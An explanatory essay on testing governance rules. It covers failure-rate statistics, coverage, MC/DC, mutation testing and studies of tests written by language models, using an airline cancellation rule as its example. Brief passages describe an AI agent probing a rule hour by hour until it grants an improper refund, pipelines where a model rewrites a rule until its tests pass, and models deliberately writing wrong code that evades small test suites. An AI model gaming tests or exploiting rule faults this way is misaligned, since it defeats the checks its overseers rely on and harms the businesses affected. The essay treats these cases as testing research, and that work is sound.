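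Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the cancellation rule is correct and a 10% chance that it contains the typo, with no other possibility. A faulty rule would pass 1,000 uniform tests with probability 0.71, so after 1,000 passes the probability of the typo is

0.1 × 0.71 / (0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 7.3%

A thousand passing tests barely change the tester's estimate of the probability that the suspected fault is present, but 10,000 lower it to about 0.4%. If the suspected fault were "less than 24" instead, 10,000 passes would lower the probability only from 10% to 8.8%, while the one boundary test would lower it to zero. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation accounts for the stronger evidence a well-chosen test provides.

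Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no useful prior can conclude. If a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, they find that its chance of surviving a further time *t* is

*R(t)* = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t₀* gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If we count requests instead of hours, a rule that has passed 1,000 random tests has a 95% chance of handling roughly the next 52 requests correctly.

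A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins. They looked for other evidence that could justify such beliefs, including a developer's track record, and found that it usually supported only modest claims.

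Someone who is 95% sure that a rule's failure rate is below 0.3% may still have to allow for a much higher chance of failure. If they have no view about what the rate is in the other 5% of cases, the worst case is that the rule always fails in them. The chance that it fails on the next request could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.3%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formalizes cautious claims by experts who are uncertain in this way.

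### Suites written by language models

A model asked for tests writes a short list of cases that look worth testing, and the earlier cases can influence the later ones. The list isn't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply, however many tests pass.

The suites are also small. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found that most models wrote about ten tests per method tested. Even if those ten were independent draws from real use, ten passes would show only that the failure rate is below 26%.

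Many of the tests repeat each other. *MIST-RL* (2026) examined suites of 20 tests that CodeRM-8B, a small model, wrote for each problem in a set of programming exercises. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions targeted code that earlier tests had already checked, so the 20 tests carried much less information than 20 independent ones would.

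A model may still be good at finding faults, the other job Hamlet and Taylor describe. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared inputs designed by an AI agent with random inputs, using submissions with known bugs for 24 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Much of what the random inputs found came early, while the agent's inputs kept exposing new bugs towards the end of the 20-input budget. A tester could reasonably use a model to look for faults and a random sample of logged requests to estimate the failure rate.

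The test sample has to come after the last change to the rule. Many pipelines let a model rewrite a rule until its tests pass, which selects for rules that pass by luck. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate rules, each wrong on 1% of requests, and each is run on 300 fresh random tests. A candidate passes all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so about five will pass. The rule of three would wrongly put the failure rate of all five below 1%. Hamlet and Taylor call a release test built from debugging tests "particularly untrustworthy". Littlewood and Strigini count only the failure-free running since the last fix, because a fix can add a worse fault than the one it removes.

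The formula also assumes that a request always gets the same decision. This is true of stateless code but not of a model applying a written policy. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports prompts that produced no failure in five runs but failed in later ones.

### When someone is looking for the failure

A failure rate is an average over many requests, but a person who wants an improper refund needs the rule to fail only once. The typo affects 0.034% of requests under uniform sampling, yet a customer who has read about it on a travel forum can get an improper refund every time by confirming a cancellation 40 hours after booking.

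Simple repetition can find a fault, even when nobody is looking for one. The faulty rule described earlier wrongly allows a cancellation when the booking is exactly 5,000 hours old. A tester drawing requests uniformly at random would need about 210,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding this fault. An AI agent told to keep trying might instead ask once an hour from hour 25, on behalf of a customer who has confirmed the cancellation but has no other ground for it. It would get 4,975 denials and then an approval, seven months after the booking.

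Failure rates also treat all wrong decisions as equally bad. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026), which deals with models of sequential decisions, corrects for this by weighting each requirement by its severity. If a random test exposes violation *j* with probability *qⱼ*, and the violation has weight *wⱼ*, the expected weight still undiscovered after *k* independent tests is

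Σ *wⱼ* (1 − *qⱼ*)^*k*

For example, suppose the airline considers the typo 100 times as serious as the "less than 24" fault. After 10,000 uniform tests, the typo contributes 100 × 0.033 = 3.3 to the sum and the other fault contributes 0.87, although the tests are far more likely to have found the typo. The weights account for severity, but each *qⱼ* is still a probability under the tester's random draws, which is irrelevant when an attacker aims at violation *j*.

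### Estimating what the tests haven't reached

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. A fuzzer may run for a week without finding a crash, and its operator must decide whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a forest contains from the ones they have caught. It treats each input as a captured animal and the path the input takes through the program as the animal's species.

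The method relies on rare species. If many paths have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

number of paths seen exactly once / number of inputs

Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in ten million, and there had been no crashes. Because an input that crashes the program in a new way would count as taking a new path, Böhme treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability.

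A related formula estimates the total number of paths. It gave about 6,370 after 12 hours of fuzzing and about 5,200 after 24 hours, but a full week of fuzzing found 5,392. The 98% coverage displayed at 24 hours was therefore too high.

If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter limit on the crash rate alone. No crashes in 124.8 million inputs would put that rate below about 2.4 in 100 million, some 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. Path counts are more useful for deciding whether more fuzzing is likely to reach anything new.

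They can also miss a wrong decision on a familiar path. Python checks the cancellation rule's conditions from left to right and stops once the result is settled, which gives five possible paths. Ten thousand uniform tests would almost certainly take each path many times. No path would be seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Yet those tests miss the "less than 24" fault 87% of the time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) acknowledges that two inputs can belong to the same species even though only one of them exposes an error.

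*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects another weakness of the Good–Turing estimate, which can be too high when a tool counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. One unusual input can reach hundreds of new pieces at once and inflate the estimate, sometimes above 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached a piece of code that no other input reached, and divide by the total number of inputs. Across eight programs, their median error in estimating the chance of reaching new code was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. On four programs with real bugs, their method still overstated the chance of finding a bug, with average errors of 38 to 348 times the true value, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing. Overstating the risk is safer than understating it, but estimates this far off are of little use for judging how often a rule actually fails.

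These estimates are harder to make when the generator learns from its results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error then rises during the run, so early results are a poor guide to later ones. A language model that reads a coverage report before writing its next tests would cause the same problem. The estimates are also hard to check on large real programs, because nobody knows how much of such a program is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes generating artificial programs for which this is known.

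Lee and Böhme tested their estimator on fuzzers that run for hours and produce enormous samples. A suite of ten tests written by a model contains almost nothing for the estimator to count. Results from a longer suite would still apply only to requests the generator can produce, a limit that Böhme notes for fuzzers. If a model writes only tests with ages below 1,000 hours, counting rare paths will not reveal a fault at 5,000 hours.

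## How the quality of a test suite is measured

Tests can prove a rule correct only under an assumption about the rule's form, and they can be used to estimate its failure rate only if they are a random sample. A suite written by a language model usually meets neither condition, so engineers evaluate the suite itself, usually by its coverage and mutation score. If there are records of real past faults, they can also count how many the tests would have caught.

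### Coverage of code

The common kinds of coverage differ in what they count as a part of the rule.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. The cancellation rule has one statement, its `return` line, so any single test gives 100%.

Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires the tests to make each decision in the code true at least once and false at least once. The rule's only decision is the whole expression after `return`, so one allowed request and one denied request achieve 100% branch coverage.

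Condition coverage requires each of the four conditions in the decision (confirmed, at most 24 hours old, airline cancelled, insured) to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Two tests are enough if one is a confirmed request that meets none of the other three conditions and the other is an unconfirmed request that meets all three. The rule should deny both, so a suite can have full condition coverage without testing a request that the rule should allow. Some tools count only the conditions that Python evaluates. Full coverage would then take five tests, because Python skips the rest of the line when the customer hasn't confirmed.

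Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also asks whether each condition matters. For every condition there must be two tests that differ only in that condition and get different decisions. The measure comes from aviation, where it applies to software at level A of the DO-178B guidance, the subject of a NASA tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues (2001), *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Testing *n* conditions in every combination takes 2^*n* tests, which NASA calls impractical in many cases. MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1. These five tests are enough for the cancellation rule:

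| Test | Confirmed | Age in hours | Airline cancelled | Insured | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 10 | no | no | allow |
| 2 | yes | 100 | yes | no | allow |
| 3 | yes | 100 | no | yes | allow |
| 4 | yes | 100 | no | no | deny |
| 5 | no | 10 | no | no | deny |

Tests 1 and 5 differ only in confirmation, and tests 1 and 4 differ only in age. Tests 2 and 3 each differ from test 4 in one ground.

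The suite scores 100% on all four measures. But if the programmer writes "less than 24" instead of "at most 24", all five tests still pass, because none uses an age of exactly 24. They also pass with the typo of 48 for 24. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that, in general, ordinary inputs can give the same line coverage as boundary values if both run the same statements.

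The five tests also miss a much larger fault. The misread "or" looks like this in code:

```python
return confirmed and age_hours <= 24 or airline_cancelled or insured
```

All five tests pass on this version and achieve full MC/DC, although it is wrong on 26,283 requests. Only test 5 has an unconfirmed customer, and that customer's booking falls under the 24-hour ground, the only ground for which the misread rule still checks confirmation. If test 5 had used the other facts from test 2 or test 3, it would have caught the fault, and the coverage score would have been the same.

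### Coverage of policies

Much of the research on testing access policies uses XACML, an older XML-based policy language. An XACML rule has an effect, either permit or deny. It may also have a target, which limits the requests it applies to, and a condition that must also be true. A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm, which determines the result when they conflict. For example, the "first-applicable" algorithm uses the effect of the first matching rule.

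Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, introduced three measures:

*policy coverage* = policies that apply to at least one test / all policies

*rule coverage* = rules that apply to at least one test / all rules

*condition coverage* = (conditions found true + conditions found false) / (2 × all conditions)

A rule "applies" here if its target matches, even if its condition is false. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) adds the requirement that the engine reach the rule before settling its decision.

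The cancellation rule can be written as a policy with three rules under first-applicable:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The customer has not confirmed | deny |
| 2 | The booking is at most 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled, or the customer is insured | permit |
| 3 | None | deny |

Suppose a test suite contains only a confirmed request to cancel a 100-hour-old booking with no ground for cancelling. The engine evaluates the first two conditions as false and reaches rule 3, so this test gives 100% policy coverage and 100% rule coverage. Condition coverage is only 50%, because the test produces two of the four possible outcomes. Two more tests bring it to 100%, both with a 100-hour-old booking and an insured customer, who has confirmed in one test but not in the other.

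None of these three tests involves a recent booking or a flight the airline cancelled. The measure treats the whole condition of rule 2 as one unit, so a programmer could delete the part about flights the airline cancelled and every test would still pass, even though the policy would then be wrong on 8,736 requests.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because it points to something nobody has tested. Martin and colleagues found that 11 hand-written requests for a conference-reviewing system reached 11 of its 15 rules. One of the four rules they did not reach let the program committee's chair read papers. The researchers also ran an official set of XACML conformance tests on 234 policies. In 172 of these, the tests reached every rule but only half of the condition outcomes, often because a policy had received a single request.

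Later researchers applied the stricter code measures to policies. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (2018) presents criteria that include decision coverage, MC/DC and coverage of pairs of rules. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of decision coverage with three outcomes, because an XACML condition can evaluate to true, false or an error. For the cancellation policy, a test of the error outcome might be a request whose age is missing or is entered as text.

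### Mutation testing

A mutation tool makes many copies of a rule, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The copies are called mutants, and each kind of change, such as replacing *and* with *or*, is called a mutation operator. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

Xu and colleagues set out three conditions that a test must meet to kill a mutant. Take the mutant of the cancellation rule that has 48 in place of 24:

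1. The test must reach the changed part. Here the customer has to have confirmed, or Python never looks at the age.
2. The change must alter the result of that part. The age has to be from 25 to 48 hours.
3. The altered result must carry through to the decision. Neither of the other grounds can hold.

Only 24 requests meet all three conditions, the same 24 that the typo gets wrong. Statement coverage guarantees at most the first.

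Here are eleven mutants of the cancellation rule and how the five MC/DC tests do against them:

| Change | Mutants | Killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one of the four conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Swap one "and" for "or", or one "or" for "and" | 3 | 3 |
| Replace "at most 24" with "less than 24", "at most 23" or "at most 25" | 3 | 0 |
| Replace the age with its absolute value | 1 | 0 |

The raw mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants, here 7/11, or 64%. Three of the four surviving mutants concern the threshold, so the suite is missing tests for it.

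No test can kill the fourth survivor, because an age is never negative and taking its absolute value changes nothing. The mutant makes the same decision as the original on all 70,088 requests, so testers call it an equivalent mutant. A suite cannot score 100% if equivalent mutants are counted, so Xu and colleagues divide by the number of non-equivalent mutants, which gives 7/10 here. For the cancellation rule, a program can identify equivalent mutants by comparing each mutant with the original on every request. For larger programs, people have traditionally examined survivors by hand.

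A normalised score divides the killed mutants by those the tests cover, meaning those whose changed part the tests run. It separates how well a suite checks what it reaches from how much it reaches. Test 5 on its own shows the danger of reading it alone. Python stops at "confirmed", so the test covers only two of the eleven mutants, the one that removes the confirmation check and the one that turns "and" into "or". It kills both. Its normalised score is 100% and its raw score is 18%. (Many tools track coverage by line, and would count all eleven as covered.)

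If the tester changes the ages in the five tests from 10 and 100 to 24 and 25, the suite kills all ten non-equivalent mutants. The code with the misread "or" still passes, because none of the mutation operators regroups the conditions. The suite also gets a perfect score when the same eleven changes are made to the misread code. A rule that is wrong on 37.5% of requests can therefore pass a suite with full MC/DC, a full mutation score and five correct expected decisions.

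### Mutation operators for policies

Operators made for ordinary programs often don't fit policies, so Martin and Xie designed eleven for XACML. One flips a rule's effect. Eight make a target or a condition always true or always false, and two change how rules or policies combine. Here is what some of them do to the three-rule cancellation policy:

| Operator | Mutant | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
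| Flip an effect | Rule 1 permits unconfirmed requests | 35,044 |
| Make a condition always true | Rule 2 permits every confirmed request | 8,736 |
| Make a condition always false | Rule 1 never takes effect | 26,308 |
| Change how rules combine | Any permit overrides every deny | 26,308 |

These changes are large. The eleven operators produce 14 mutants of this policy. Two only switch off rule 3, which makes no difference if the engine denies any request that no rule permits. Each of the other 12 is wrong on at least 8,736 requests, and the three tests at 100 hours kill them all. A policy with a threshold of 48, or with no 24-hour ground at all, would still pass those tests. Martin and Xie acknowledge the gap and say further operators should change attributes and the functions inside conditions.

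In their own experiment, Martin and Xie tested 11 policies with 50 random requests each. On average, the requests covered 89% of the rules but killed only 47% of the mutants. Requests generated by comparing altered versions of each policy covered 99% of the rules and killed 59% of the mutants. Some of the surviving mutants may have been equivalent to the original policy, and the scores don't exclude these. The tool used to detect equivalent mutants flagged fewer than 1%, but it couldn't handle changes to conditions or to some combining algorithms. The suites killed fewer than 11% of the mutants that changed how rules or policies combine, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those mutants were equivalent.

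The earlier study by Martin and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They took 50 random requests for each of ten policies and kept only the requests that raised coverage. The smaller suites had 92% fewer requests and the same coverage, but they killed 23% fewer mutants on average, so some of the discarded requests could detect faults that the remaining ones missed.

*XACMUT* (Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues, 2013) extended the earlier sets of operators for XACML 2.0. The 14 operators that Xu and colleagues use for XACML 3.0 also add or remove a "not", change the order of rules, delete a rule, or delete one alternative from a target, but none changes a number.

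Xu and colleagues also explain that rule coverage does poorly because a test that makes a rule take effect can't distinguish that rule from a copy whose condition is always true. In the experiments they review, suites built for rule coverage scored between 50% and 64%, and suites built for MC/DC scored between 98% and 100%. But MC/DC suites scored as low as 50% on some other policies. A difference inside one rule often has no effect on the result when another rule gives the same answer.

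### A perfect score for a wrong rule

Every expected decision so far has been right. Now suppose the programmer typed 48 instead of 24. A program generates 16 tests from the faulty code, one for each combination of the three yes-or-no facts at 48 hours and at 49 hours. It uses whatever the code returns as the expected decision, so all 16 tests must pass.

The suite has 100% coverage by every measure, and its mutation score is also 100% for mutants that use the three facts and one age threshold. As in the earlier proof, any rule of that form that passes all 16 tests must decide every request exactly as the faulty rule does, so the suite kills every non-equivalent mutant of that form.

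One of those mutants has 24 in place of 48. It is the correct rule, and killing it counts toward the score.

A reviewer could easily miss the problem, because 15 of the 16 expected decisions are right. The wrong one allows a confirmed customer with no other ground to cancel at 48 hours. If someone later corrects the threshold, that test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. Shen warns of this problem in tests generated from an access policy, where an error in the policy becomes an expected result unless an administrator inspects the tests.

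Adding a correct test doesn't fix the mutation score. Suppose the airline adds a test that expects "deny" for a confirmed request at 30 hours with no other ground. The test fails on the faulty rule. But mutation testing requires a suite that passes, so the tester must either correct the rule or leave out the test. For this reason, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* does not apply mutation analysis to code that may already be faulty. Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a failing test adds to it as much as a passing one. Shi and colleagues note that this includes tests that fail only because their expected results are wrong.

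Coverage measures how much of the written rule the tests ran. The mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the rule's present behavior, for the kinds of change the operators make. This is useful once people have established that the present behavior is right and want to protect it from later edits. The airline's intent could affect either measure only through the tests' expected decisions, which in this example came from the code.

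The expected answers could come from a source other than the policy. *Testing Access Control Policies against Intended Access Rights* (Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues, 2016) proposes checking a policy against a separate statement of who should have access to what, which can be as informal as a table. If the airline's table said 24 hours, the comparison could expose the typo, as long as the comparison included an age from 25 to 48 hours.

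### Detecting real past faults

A third measure uses faults that people have already found and fixed. A test detects a past fault if it passes on the fixed version and fails on the faulty one. A suite's score is the share of past faults that at least one of its tests detects.

Suppose the airline corrects the threshold from 48 to 24 and keeps both versions. Three tests of a confirmed customer with no other ground then fare as follows:

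| Age in hours | Expected | On the faulty version | On the fixed version | Detects the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | deny | fails | passes | yes |
| 100 | deny | passes | passes | no |
| 48 | allow | passes | fails | no |

The last test is the incorrect one from the 16-test suite. It contributed to a perfect mutation score, but it gets no credit here because the fixed version independently checks its expected decision.

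For ordinary software, researchers have collected pairs of faulty and fixed program versions. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* uses one such collection, Defects4J, which contains 854 faults from 17 Java projects. Researchers also use Defects4J to test whether coverage and mutation scores predict the detection of real faults, with mixed results.

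Past faults can show how well a method of writing tests works, but not how good a suite is for a new rule whose faults nobody has found yet. Records of past faults probably include too few that made a rule allow too much, since few people complain about those. The "fixed" version of a rule may also contain other faults, and a test that expects one of the resulting wrong decisions will look correct.

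### Testing the ToolGuardian policy

Few builders of agent policies report any of these measures. *ToolGuardian*, by Arun Ravindran and Saurabh Deochake, is unusually open about what its tests do not check. They wrote its policy in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver derives each decision from rules and facts. The policy determines whether an agent may install a tool and, later, whether it may use the tool for a particular task.

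For the second job, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios. Twelve involved a single action, and eight involved a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. The policy decided all 20 correctly, as did a version in ordinary Python and one in which a language model applied written instructions. Because they had designed the scenarios together with the rules, they conclude that the result shows that the code matches its specification but is little evidence of how well the scenarios cover real deployments.

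The results were worse where the right answer didn't depend on the rules. The test of the installation decision used 16 tools, eight harmless and eight deliberately malicious. Given the fullest evidence about each tool, the logic-based policy got 13 right, but it rejected two harmless tools and admitted a malicious one with restrictions.

Ravindran and Deochake also removed parts of the policy to check whether the 20 scenarios would detect the loss, which resembles mutation testing with very large mutations. Without its logic for sequences of actions, the Python version wrongly allowed four scenarios. A further simplified version got eight wrong, and the language model got five wrong without explicit rules in its instructions. The scenarios therefore detect the loss of whole blocks of policy. But the researchers weakened only the Python and language-model versions, so the experiment gives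 no mutation score for the logic-based rules.

They recommend that future policies come with rule-coverage tests, mutation tests, independently written scenarios and formal proofs of critical safety properties. Rule coverage would reveal any rule that none of the 20 scenarios uses, and mutation tests would show whether the scenarios catch a smaller error, such as one missing exception. Independently written scenarios make it less likely that the rules and the tests share the same misunderstanding.

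## Experiments on test suites written by language models

The five MC/DC tests for the cancellation rule had full coverage and still passed a version that was wrong on 26,283 requests. This constructed example shows that such a failure is possible. Measuring how often it happens takes experiments, which researchers have run mostly on ordinary software, often with the past faults collected in Defects4J.

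### Tests written by people

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known comparison of coverage with effectiveness. They built suites of set sizes by drawing at random from the tests a Java project's developers had written, and measured each suite's effectiveness by its mutation score. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. A suite of 3,000 tests will usually reach more code and catch more faults than a suite of 30, so coverage and mutation score rise together even if coverage itself doesn't make a suite more effective.

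When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness dropped to between low and moderate. They concluded that it is "not generally safe to assume that effectiveness is correlated with coverage" (quoted in Never Work in Theory, 2021). Papadakis and co-workers (2018) used Defects4J to study whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults, and similarly found that most of the relationship disappeared once they held suite size fixed. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) returned to the role of suite size and proposed a way to assess how well a set of testing goals represents a particular fault.

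### Eleven models and 318 faulty methods

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both studies on tests written by language models. They selected 318 Java methods from the 17 projects in Defects4J, each with a faulty version and a fixed one. Eleven models wrote a test suite for each version, and two of them did so twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. These 13 settings produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

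Zhao and colleagues analysed their data in three ways, and the results depend on which one is used. For the first two, they repeatedly drew 100 methods with their suites and recorded each draw's average coverage, average mutation score and share of faults detected. The pooled view combines draws from all the models, and the within-model view covers the draws from one model at a time. The between-models view replaces the draws with 13 points, one for each model, each summarising everything that model wrote.

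The table gives the correlation *r* between each measure and the share of real faults detected, for tests written from the fixed code. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Pooled | Within one model | Between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.861 |
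| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | below 0.4 | 0.863 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.511 | below 0.4 | 0.493 |

Models whose tests reach more branches on average also tend to find more faults, which may be because better models do both. The correlation of 0.861 is also imprecise because it is based on only thirteen points. If we treat them as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96.

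Among suites written by the same model, a batch with higher coverage is hardly more likely to find faults than a batch with lower coverage. An airline could use average branch coverage to choose which model should write its tests, but coverage would then be a poor guide to whether that model's suite for the airline's cancellation rule is good. None of the three views compares single suites, because the smallest unit in each is a batch of 100.

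Suite size mattered much less than in the older studies. The pooled correlation between the number of tests and the raw mutation score was 0.031. When Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to five tests, the between-models correlation for branch coverage was 0.855, almost the same as before. They think size mattered more in the older studies because of how the suites were built. A larger random sample of a project's tests covers more code simply because it contains more tests, whereas a model writing tests for one method writes roughly as many as the method seems to need.

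Inozemtseva and Holmes found that all kinds of coverage were almost perfectly correlated and suggested reporting the simplest. But in the new data, the correlation between branch coverage and modified condition coverage was 0.709, so a stricter measure can add information.

### When the code is already faulty

All of those correlations come from tests written from correct code. An airline is in the same situation if it has the right rule and wants to notice when a later edit breaks it. A rule that a model has just written is different, because the code may already contain a fault when the test writer reads it.

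Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the coverage analysis with tests written from the faulty versions. Coverage now predicted detection only weakly in all three views, including the one between models. They did not run mutation analysis on these tests because it requires a suite that passes.

One example is `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that checks whether two pieces of text have the same contents. It should ignore which of Java's text types, such as `String` or `StringBuilder`, each piece uses. The faulty version uses a built-in comparison that returns false unless both are of type `String`. A model that read the fixed version wrote a test expecting "abc" in a `String` to equal "abc" in a `StringBuilder`. The same model, given the same prompt but the faulty version, wrote a test expecting them to be unequal. That test runs the faulty line, so it adds to coverage, but it will fail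 when somebody fixes the method.

A better model might avoid this mistake, since the method's name and ordinary knowledge of Java both suggest the right answer. Code for a governance rule often contains fewer clues. For example, a model reading `age_hours <= 48` would find nothing in that check to suggest that the airline wanted a 24-hour limit.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests preserve a fault in this way. They took 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could catch. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code, and it wrote tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behavior and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.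 Most of the others either passed on both the faulty and the correct code or failed on both.

Even the small share of revealing tests is larger than ordinary test generators would produce. These tools normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, and a test that reveals a fault in that code has to fail. Charoosaei and colleagues included tests that still failed after the model had revised them for six rounds. Every revealing test was in this group, so ordinary tools would have discarded them all.

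After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that asserted a fault still passed only on the faulty code. The inserted faults were mutants, though, and real mistakes may be easier or harder for a model to recognize.

Giving the model a written description of what the code should do has helped less than one might hope. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined programs written by five models. The test generator received a plain-language specification and inputs known to trigger the faults, but the corrected suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the inputs triggered the faults, the problem must have been in the expected results.

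Newer models do better on a somewhat different task. *VIBEPASS* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, on buggy solutions. When told about the bug, the models produced a valid input 86.4% of the time on average, but they produced a test that separated the faulty solution from a correct one only 61.3% of the time.

### When every suite has full coverage

Zhao and colleagues studied models from 2025. With models from the first half of 2026 and smaller programs, coverage no longer distinguishes good test suites from bad ones.

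In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 test suites, one for each combination of 100 Python classes, four prompts and ten configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. For all 40 combinations of prompt and configuration, median line and branch coverage were both 100% among the suites that ran, but average mutation scores ranged from 84.3% to 96.2%. Across suites, the mutation score had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage.

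This is compatible with the strong correlation between models in the Java study, where coverage still varied. Coverage can't rank models that all score 100%, which will often happen with governance rules because they are short. For example, two tests give the cancellation rule full branch coverage.

The choice of prompt made only a small difference. The longest prompt, at 77 lines, included an explicit request for tests that would fail if anyone changed an operator, a constant or a condition. It gave the best average mutation score in seven of the ten configurations, but the gap between the best and worst prompt for a model was usually below four percentage points. It also had the lowest share of suites that ran, 48.8%, compared with 57.1% for the shortest prompt.

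The share of suites that ran varied far more across models than the mutation scores did. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-5.2 with reasoning produced working suites for 77.8% of the classes and DeepSeek Reasoner for 16.5%. Most of the Claude models' failures occurred because the prompt sometimes gave the class name with the wrong capitalization and the model copied it. Al-Ahmad and colleagues excluded suites that didn't run from the mutation averages, so the highest score in the study, DeepSeek Reasoner's 96.2%, is based on only seven classes.

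These experiments measured how well tests detected mutants, not real faults. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) used real Python bugs and found that tests written by models and by people had nearly equal coverage but detected faults at very different rates. It recommends generating tests while a bug is being fixed, when the model can read about the bug.

### Using mutants to find and fill gaps

Rule-based tools produce many mutants that almost any test would catch, which makes a high mutation score easier to reach. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, instead showed a model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a subtly wrong solution that would pass them all. They then ran each mutant on a much larger suite for the same problem. If the mutant passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, it contained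 a real fault that the original tests had missed.

The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this on the first attempt for about 88% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 79.1% of the 378 in the MBPP benchmark. Without access to the tests, the same model did it for 12.2% and 23.0%. Only 4.4% and 5.7% of the mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool, did the same.

The original suites were small, like many that models write, averaging 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. A model that can read such a suite can usually write a wrong program that passes it. The experiment doesn't measure how often these suites miss ordinary mistakes, because the model was trying to evade the tests. But a pipeline that shows a model the tests and lets it rewrite a rule until they pass could also end up accepting a wrong rule.

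The larger suites had gaps too. 65 of Gemini's mutants passed both suites. One of the researchers examined them by hand and classed 49 as real faults, nine as equivalent to the correct solution and seven as depending on an ambiguity in the task. One problem, for example, asks how often one string occurs inside another, but none of its tests used an empty string.

An airline could use the method on its own suite. For example, a model given the five MC/DC tests might return the cancellation rule with a threshold of 48 hours. That would show that the suite needs a test with a confirmed customer who has no other ground and a booking 25 to 48 hours old. Someone would still have to supply the expected decision for that test.

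Other systems automate the next step by giving surviving mutants back to the model that writes the tests. Meta uses a related method on its own apps. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MutGen and reports results on 204 Java programs with Llama 3.3, an open model. For one program, ordinary prompting produced a suite with 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. For another, which checks whether a date is valid, the score rose from 53% with ordinary prompting to 100% after two rounds of MutGen. Without the mutants, the model tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month but skip day 1, where a test would detect a changed boundary.

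| Method | Mutation score, HumanEval-Java | Mutation score, LeetCode-Java |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoSuite, a search-based test generator | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| The same model without mutants in the prompt | 77.9% | 69.9% |
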